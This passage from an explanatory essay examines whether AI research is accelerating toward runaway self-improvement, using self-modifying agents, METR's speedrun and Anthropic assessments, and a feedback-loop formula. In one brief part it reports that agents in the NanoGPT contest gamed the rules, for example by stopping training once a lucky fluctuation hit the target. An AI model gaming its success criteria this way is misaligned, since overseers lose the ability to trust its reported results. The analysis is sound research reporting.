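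After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had written themselves more precise editing tools and added steps in which the agent tries a task several times and a model picks the best attempt. Keeping the weaker versions was useful, because two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had performed worse than their own parents.

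The most interesting result for the runaway question comes from a comparison run in which the original agent made all the changes. Its descendants got better at the benchmark but never redesigned any agents themselves. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains quickly tapered off, whereas the full system kept improving. This suggests that the better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two abilities go together because an agent changes itself by writing code. That assumption is reasonable up to a point, but fixing a reported bug is easier to specify than deciding what a better agent would need.

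They also took the software that the agents had written and put other models inside it. The table gives the scores on SWE-bench.

| Model | Original software | Best evolved software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The improvements therefore worked for more than one model, although o3-mini gained much less from them. The best agent performed about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, but worse than the leading commercial agents.

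Later systems have worked on the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, which people had fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how well their whole line of descendants does. For example, it would choose an agent that scores 40% but has descendants at 52% over one that scores 45% and has descendants at 44%. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents go further and let the agent edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. That brings them closer to Schmidhuber's idea, except that they still judge each change by testing it.

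### Changing the training

Unlike the programs described above, SEAL changes the model's weights. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced it in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model reads a passage and writes its own study notes, such as a list of the passage's implications. It trains on those notes, then answers questions without seeing the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that led to better answers, so it gradually learns to write material it can learn from.

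The model answered about a third of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone. Training on notes it wrote itself raised this to roughly 40%, and learning to write better notes raised it to 47%. The last seven points came from an improvement in how the model learns. But the researchers supplied the passages, questions, answers and training algorithm. The model also began to forget earlier passages when it studied many in a row.

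Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works on almost any kind of program that a computer can score. It keeps a collection of candidate programs, uses Gemini models to suggest changes to the promising ones, and tests the results. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists two of the gains that Google reported. One program recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power by making better use of its data centres. Another sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23%.

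In this case a model did help to train its own successors, but Google DeepMind reported that this cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1%. That implies the piece of code it improved had accounted for roughly a twentieth of the work, so even a large gain on that code produced only a small gain overall.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a coding agent try to improve the training of a small language model. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better than before, and then tries another change. Karpathy calls the system autoresearch. Over two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026).

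Karpathy then applied the changes to a larger model in *nanochat*, his open-source program for training small language models. Its leaderboard tracks the time needed to match GPT-2 on an eight-chip machine. His notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* allow a comparison with earlier records.

| Change | Found by | Hours to match GPT-2 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, January 2026 | Karpathy | 3.04 | |
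| Less precise arithmetic | Karpathy | 2.91 | 4% |
| Larger batches of text per step | Karpathy | 2.76 | 5% |
| Different training text | A contributor, then Karpathy | 2.02 | 27% |
| The agent's changes, March 2026 | autoresearch | 1.80 | 11% |

Karpathy had missed all of the agent's changes when he tuned the program by hand, and together they produced a bigger gain than either of his own two gains. The largest saving came from new training data. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent can't change the training data because it isn't allowed to edit the code that prepares it.

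Most of the agent's improvements were adjustments to numerical settings. Critics objected that a conventional search program would have found many of them faster, and Cunningham and Shetty quote Karpathy's view that this was not yet novel research. Before a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a similar project run by other people. He reported that this round cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, partly through changes to the model's design.

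Autoresearch is also not yet a self-improvement loop. The agent sped up the training of a model far weaker than itself, but this did not improve the agent.

What people held fixed differs from system to system.

| System | What it changed | Model doing the work | Judge | Also fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around the model | Fixed | Coding benchmarks | Selection rules, hardware |
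| SEAL | Its training data and so its weights | Changed | Questions with known answers | Training algorithm, passages, hardware |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including some of Gemini's training code | Fixed during a run | Automatic tests | The problems and goals |
| autoresearch | The training code of a small model | Fixed | Prediction of unseen text | Training data, time limit, hardware |

People chose the goal in all four.

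### Why a fixed model should level off

The software around a model determines what input the model gets, which tools it can use and how often it can try again. Better software can fix failures caused by clumsy tools, but not those caused by the model's limited ability. For example, an agent might solve 20 of 100 programming tasks, fail 40 because it loses track of its files, and fail the other 40 because the problems are too hard for the model. Perfect tools would raise its score to about 60.

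More attempts can raise this limit if the agent can tell which one worked, but they use more computation and don't help with tasks the model never solves. The model must also think of the improvements to its own software, and it will tend to run out of good ones.

Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits their system, though they leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. Python can express any computation, including one that trains a new model, so an agent that edits its own code could in principle overcome this limit by replacing its underlying model. They left this out because training a model takes too much computation.

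### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, describe the levelling off with a picture of an apple tree. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. A robot picks faster and more cheaply than a person but can reach only the lower branches. After spending x_A on the robot and x_H on people, the share of apples still on the tree is:

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

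Here λ is the share of apples within the robots' reach, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which robots and people find apples for a given amount of money. The first term covers the low branches, where both can pick, and the second covers the high branches, which only people can reach.

In the next table, the robot can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as quickly per dollar as people do. The columns show what the robot and the people would each pick alone.

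| Money spent | Robot | People |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

The robot is the better buy for jobs costing up to just over $5,000, and people are for larger ones. But a sensible employer would switch to people well before that, after spending about $1,800 on the robot. By then the robot has cleared most of the low branches, so on these numbers an extra dollar spent on people gets more apples picked.

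The model explains why a laboratory can't get a year's work by running an agent 50 times, even if the agent can do a week of a researcher's work for a small fee. The first run finds the improvements within the agent's reach, and the other 49 have nothing left to find. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents on well-studied problems in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Either way, the gain comes once for each generation of models, so progress jumps when a better model arrives instead of settling at a permanently higher speed.

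They concede that real progress would look smoother, partly because each human discovery gives the agents something new to adjust. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the company Prime Intellect, describes an experiment that shows how much this can matter. Two coding agents, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 training runs over about two weeks in a contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible. The better agent got down to 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

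The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. But when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, they failed to improve on the baseline, and in the main runs they needed new human records to keep making progress. The Claude agent found one of the most useful methods only because its operators had to restart it, after which it checked people's published work again. The agents also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work, and regards the result as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

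### What $10,000 buys

The contest is a variant of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set standard on eight chips. In a note from April, METR (2026) sorted the contest's first 77 records by how original their ideas were. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The official history credits AI agents with a share in four records, and METR rated the originality of all four as shallow or moderate. One of those agents found that the program was silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had overlooked for months.

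Four cases prove little, as METR says, especially since most recent human records were no deeper and nobody knows how many failed attempts came before them. An agent limited to shallow ideas can also make a lot of progress if other people keep producing ideas it can use. METR attributes about a 21-fold speed-up to shallow and moderate ideas, out of 31-fold in total, but many of those ideas came from outside the contest. One record gained 30% mainly by adopting a new software library, which took expertise to write.

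In July, METR (2026) measured the agents' returns in money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would make equal progress. In the apple table, that horizon is just over $5,000, and below it the agent makes more progress for the same money. To price human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. The resulting estimate was about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% of training time saved.

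METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each, starting from record 78. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real saving of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 saved about 1%. At METR's rate, people with $10,000 would have saved about 4%.

The newer models kept improving as they spent more, but each further gain cost about twice as much as the last. For humans, the cost of a 1% saving hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. This surprised METR, which doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

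The contest's maintainer would have accepted only part of the agents' gains, about 60% for Opus 4.8 and half for GPT-5.5. He liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by timing each step, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". Some exploited the rules. One stopped the training as soon as the model first reached the target, so a lucky fluctuation could count as success.

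The dollar figures depend heavily on what it would cost people to save 1% of the time. If it cost $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the agents' costs, and METR thinks a better set-up would waste less. It doesn't expect this to raise the maximum saving much, so the flattening of the curve is a firmer result than the horizon. The starting point also included some improvements by AI, so some of the easiest gains had already been made. The Decoder points out that the study tested agents working alone, while most researchers work with them.

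### When the model improves between rounds

Each agent in these results kept the same model throughout. A defender of the runaway can reply that a laboratory can use the gains to train a better model, which can then find harder improvements. The NanoGPT results give this some support. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no measurable savings, while their successors GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made modest ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's software also produced a larger gain when run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude model that had written it.

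The next models may do better again. Claude Opus 5, which METR didn't test, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, up from 1.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. The Decoder suggests that the same ability to explore could help in the speedrun, which is plausible but untested.

However, laboratories trained the better models in these comparisons using human researchers and a growing supply of chips, not the agents' own improvements. For a runaway, each generation would have to contribute enough to produce the next advance without that help. Saving 1.5% of the time on a 100-day training run would bring the next model forward by a day and a half.

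Cunningham and Shetty turn this into a condition by letting the robot grow taller as it eats the apples it picks. Progress sustains itself without further human work only if:

f(λ) × β > 1

In this version, λ is the robot's height, f(λ) is how densely apples hang at that height, and β is how much height each apple adds. As in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, the threshold is 1. Below it, each gain in reach leads to a smaller one and growth dies out, while above it the gains get larger. Because the density can change with height, the robot might grow quickly through a stretch full of apples and then stop below a bare one. A few generations of rising gains would not rule out such a stop.

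The density probably also varies between parts of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where tests are quick and inexpensive, and less well at pre-training, where finding out whether an idea works at full size can take a great deal of computation. A direct test of the reply would hold people and chips constant, use the agents' improvements to train the next agent, and compare the gains from round to round. This would cost very little with a model the size of GPT-2, but such a model can't do the research, and models capable of it cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

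## How much of AI research AI now does

The agents in METR's speedrun tests worked alone on one small program. In a leading laboratory, AI systems work alongside many researchers on much larger models. To describe how much these systems contribute, a company may report the share of its code that AI writes, the share of its research that AI leads, how much AI speeds up a person or a task, or how much faster its models are improving. Only the last figure measures AI progress, and it can be far smaller than the others suggest.

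Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time coding and AI removes 80% of that. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 76, because the 30 days of coding shrink to six while the other 70, spent on thinking, meetings and waiting for experiments, stay the same. Research therefore runs about 1.3 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would run only about 1.4 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of this speedup. If AI wrote every line but people spent 15 days checking the code, the project would take 85 days, and research would run just under 1.2 times as fast.

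Faster research speeds up the models' progress by a smaller factor, because better models also come from more chips. On the trends that Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute grows elevenfold a year, and better algorithms account for a factor of three in that growth. If work on algorithms ran 1.3 times as fast and nothing else changed, the same elevenfold gain would take about ten and a half months instead of twelve, making overall progress about 14% faster.

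### Code written and research led

Anthropic reported that Claude's share of its merged code had passed 80% by May 2026. It also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If people still wrote 20% of that code, each of them was writing 1.6 times as much as before. Their true share may be well under 20%, but Claude's large share doesn't mean that people had stopped writing code.

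"Merged" means that the company accepted the code into its shared codebase, which is a stricter standard than passing automatic tests. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Even accepted code may not matter much, since a script used once to draw a chart counts as much per line as a change to the training method. Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, and The Decoder reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at the company.

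In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, a measure that comes closer to research. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. By Anthropic's count, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude helped judge its own contribution. This is a weakness, as it is when R-Zero marks its own maths questions, but it doesn't make the figure wrong.

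If Claude did 26% of the work with no human effort and sped up nothing else, people would finish all of it about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or much larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%. So the index doesn't measure the overall speed-up either.

Some forecasters have extended the trend. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a simple model to estimate 99% automation in about 2032. The rise from 1% to 26% is a poor guide to how quickly the remaining 74% will be automated, because companies usually hand over the easiest work first.

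In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in. This count covers only successful tasks, so people may have been more involved in the work as a whole.

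OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

Tests of whole research projects suggest why people are still involved. AI can now reproduce published results fairly easily. Anthropic points to CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. But in these tests people had already chosen the question and designed the experiment, and the right answer was known.

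Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed those advantages. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. Still, the result fits the companies' statements that their systems can do much of the work once a person has decided what is worth doing and can tell whether it has succeeded.

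### Faster tasks and faster people

Kwa (2026) argued in July that an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code figures implies that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of a researcher there. He presented this as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

His conclusion seems to conflict with the 100-day project, in which even instant coding made research only 1.4 times as fast. But that project always needs the same amount of code, so the laboratory would write only 1.3 or 1.4 times as much code as before. An eightfold increase suggests that researchers have changed how they work. For instance, they might write a program to try 200 settings instead of spending a week working out which three to try.

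In a simple economic model, research output is proportional to C^a × W^(1 − a), where C is the amount of code, W is the amount of all other work, and a measures how much code matters. If a is one-third, eight times as much code doubles output, and if a is one-fifth, it raises output by about 50%. These gains depend on Kwa's assumption that each line is worth as much as a line from before 2025 and is no more long-winded. If agents take twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and with a at one-third, output grows by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2. The assumption about code quality is the weakest part of his argument, because Anthropic itself warns about the eightfold figure.

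Controlled experiments have found smaller effects, though on different people and with older models. METR's trial in early 2025 found that open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later round, which METR (2026) reported in February, returning developers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because the later experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

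In surveys, people's estimates of how much AI helps them depend on what is asked. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, academics and company founders. Respondents estimated that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR explains the gap with the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. If AI cuts the work from 20 hours to one, she has worked 20 times as fast. But without AI she might have drawn a plain chart in half an hour and learned nearly as much.

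Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In a survey of 130 employees that the company reported in June, the median respondent said AI made them four times as productive. By October, informal Slack polls put the average at about 12 times for people using the best internal model, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide ones. For example, engineers who write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

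METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys before, when the company was arguing for the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a survey to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. The survey was poorly framed, with too few participants and answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed about the risk mainly because its own tests had shown what the model couldn't do, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

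METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research. METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the review doesn't apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Six months later, METR was measuring the kind of acceleration it had described.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

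The most detailed outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount and unreleased models' scores.

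They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025. The result depends on which models and methods the comparison uses.

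| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The estimate across all developers is 1.1 times, which would mean the pace hardly changed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

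METR lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. These models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. People outside the company can't test the unreleased ones.

METR also warns that the index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, so the scores could rise faster than the models' ability to choose a promising research question. The period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look like an acceleration. But if AI takes over more research tasks, the figure could soon be too low.

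### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company's progress can speed up without AI doing any research, for instance when people invent a new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, predicted data that Epoch had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

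METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of the causes.

If that is right, work on methods and data must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. In the trends from Genewein and colleagues, computing power supplies more than half of the yearly gain. If growth in computing power is unchanged, everything else must improve about three times as fast for overall progress to run 1.9 times as fast. This calculation is rough, because those trends describe the whole field and Anthropic's may differ. It makes the staff's reports of large gains somewhat easier to believe, although 12 times still looks far too high for the company.

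Extra staff, more chips for experiments or better data could also have sped things up. A runaway would have to continue on a fixed supply of people and chips, so it matters how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR's interviews suggest that AI has so far helped mainly as an assistant. Employees said that its fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of the speed-up, though METR saw some signs that they would soon matter more.

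METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including a detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to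 combine it.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material each one covers.

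### Had AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

METR's estimate seems at first to contradict Anthropic's own position. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In September it still reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month.

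The two positions differ less than they seem, because METR's factor of two covers acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic's statement covers only the part due to AI. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would raise the speed to about 1.7 times, which is less than the doubling in Anthropic's statement. At the same 80% share, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times its old speed for AI alone to double the pace. That is above METR's main estimate but well inside its confidence interval, so AI may or may not have doubled the pace by October.

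The dates differ too. Anthropic's August report covered models that existed in mid-July, while METR's figure includes models that finished training as late as October. An acceleration can also reach a factor of two in one month without lasting.

But the timing doesn't fully account for the public wording in August. METR read a private version of the same report, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right, since no measurement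 of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI has accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

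McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks and say where it stood relative to its policy.

### Who gains from the figures

Anthropic has commercial reasons to want both high and low numbers. It sells Claude to programmers and researchers, so reports that Claude does much of the company's own research help to sell it. In June, when Anthropic published its figures on code, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). By the time of METR's assessment the sale was due within weeks, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* described it as possibly the largest ever. But a figure above one of Anthropic's own thresholds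 could oblige the company to take costly precautions or strengthen the case for regulation. That concern might explain the careful wording about a factor of two, though the wording may simply reflect honest doubt.

OpenAI sells the kind of agents whose research skills it measures, and it both defined "automated research intern" and chose the test for having built one. Many of the employees who answer the polls probably own shares, which would also give them a stake in the results.

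METR has much less to gain. Anthropic invited it to do the assessment, but METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates. They do give it free use of their models, including for its own research. It also depends on their goodwill for access to internal data, which could make it reluctant to offend them, though it has published criticisms of two of Anthropic's risk reports.

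These checks exist only because the companies allow them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. It recommends collecting the existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. thezvi proposes that Congress subpoena the unredacted version of METR's report.

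## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself

Even if AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, progress might continue at the new speed without accelerating further. For a runaway to happen without extra people or chips, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Cunningham and colleagues expressed this requirement as a formula and applied it to public data. In September 2026 they concluded that the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration, by a factor of just under two, but was probably getting stronger.

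### The condition and its numbers

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve in the long run when research effort rises by 1%. Research effort combines the human researchers, the computation they use for experiments and the AI systems that help them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by comparing the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the leading laboratories' staff and chips, which gives a return of about 1.

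The authors estimate the effect of algorithms on capability from models' ECI scores. A model's score rises by about 4.5 points when its developers double its training computation, and the authors assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The formula uses natural logarithms, so this number becomes 6.5, the gain in points when effective computation grows 2.7-fold.

There is almost no direct evidence of how much a model's capability raises research effort, but it is possible to calculate how large the effect must be for growth to accelerate. With the other two parameters set at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive. If algorithms become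 twice as efficient, the next model scores 4.5 points higher, and at about 15% per point this nearly doubles research effort. That is just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so growth stays exponential.

The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. When algorithms become twice as efficient, research effort rises by only about 48%, so the acceleration dies out.

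### How far to trust the 9%

The fourfold uplift is the least reliable number because it comes from the staff's own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8. The calculation also assumes that making people more productive makes all research more productive to the same degree, although much of the effort is running experiments on chips. If people account for a third of the effort, roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of training costs, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6 times. Each ECI point then raises total effort by about 3%, a fifth of the increase required to sustain the loop.

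The result could also be too low. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimates that algorithms across the whole training process improve tenfold a year. If so, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the fourfold uplift would exceed. But research effort may have grown faster than assumed here. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as extra research effort, each unit of effort has achieved less.

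Budgets offer another way to estimate the effect of capability on research. Earlier work on the trade-off between training a better model and running more copies implies that one extra ECI point is equivalent to having 15–30% more AI researchers. This gain applies only to the part of research that AI does. If a laboratory spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI systems, a point would add at most 3% to its total research effort. To reach 15%, it would need to spend at least half the budget this way, and at the lower end of the range even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No laboratory publishes this share, but the authors think it is still low.

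But the share is probably rising, and the loop gets stronger as it rises because each gain in capability affects more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither GPT-1 nor GPT-2 could do any research. An average since February 2025 therefore probably understates the latest value.

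### The same sum with later figures

More evidence on uplift has appeared since the authors chose their figures, though none of it fits the formula exactly. Before METR's assessment, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt thought AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, whereas the researchers themselves had reported a factor of four. By October, staff who used the company's best internal model put the factor at 12.

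METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace does not rely on self-reports. If AI alone made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast and computing power kept growing at its usual rate, work on algorithms must have run about 2.6 times as fast. In the table, this counts as a 2.6-fold rise in research effort. The best internal model's ECI score isn't public, so the last two rows use an assumed score 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

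| Evidence | Gain | ECI points | Strength of the loop if the gain applies to all research effort | Strength if it applies to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey on Mythos Preview | 4 times | 16 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Greenblatt's estimate | 1.6 times | 16 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Staff polls in October | 12 times | 20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| METR's estimate, AI's part only | 2.6 times | 20 | 0.31 | |

None of these reaches 1. The staff polls look much less extreme if they apply to only a third of the effort, because total effort then rises 2.3 times, close to the 2.6 that METR's estimate implies. Greenblatt's figure may be too low for the later models. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

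The table gives averages over about a year and a half, and the loop could have crossed the threshold near the end of that period. The staff's estimates doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model. At 15% per point, a doubling corresponds to 4.5 points. If the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher, and the estimates describe all research effort, the loop was strong enough to sustain itself over those months. If they describe only a third of it, the gap would have to be under 1.5 points. Claude's score had been rising by about a point a month and has probably sped up since, so a few months could easily have brought more than 4.5 points. A constant exaggeration in the polls wouldn't affect this comparison, but the polls are weak evidence, and the result depends on a score that Anthropic hasn't published.

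### Naam's factor of five to ten

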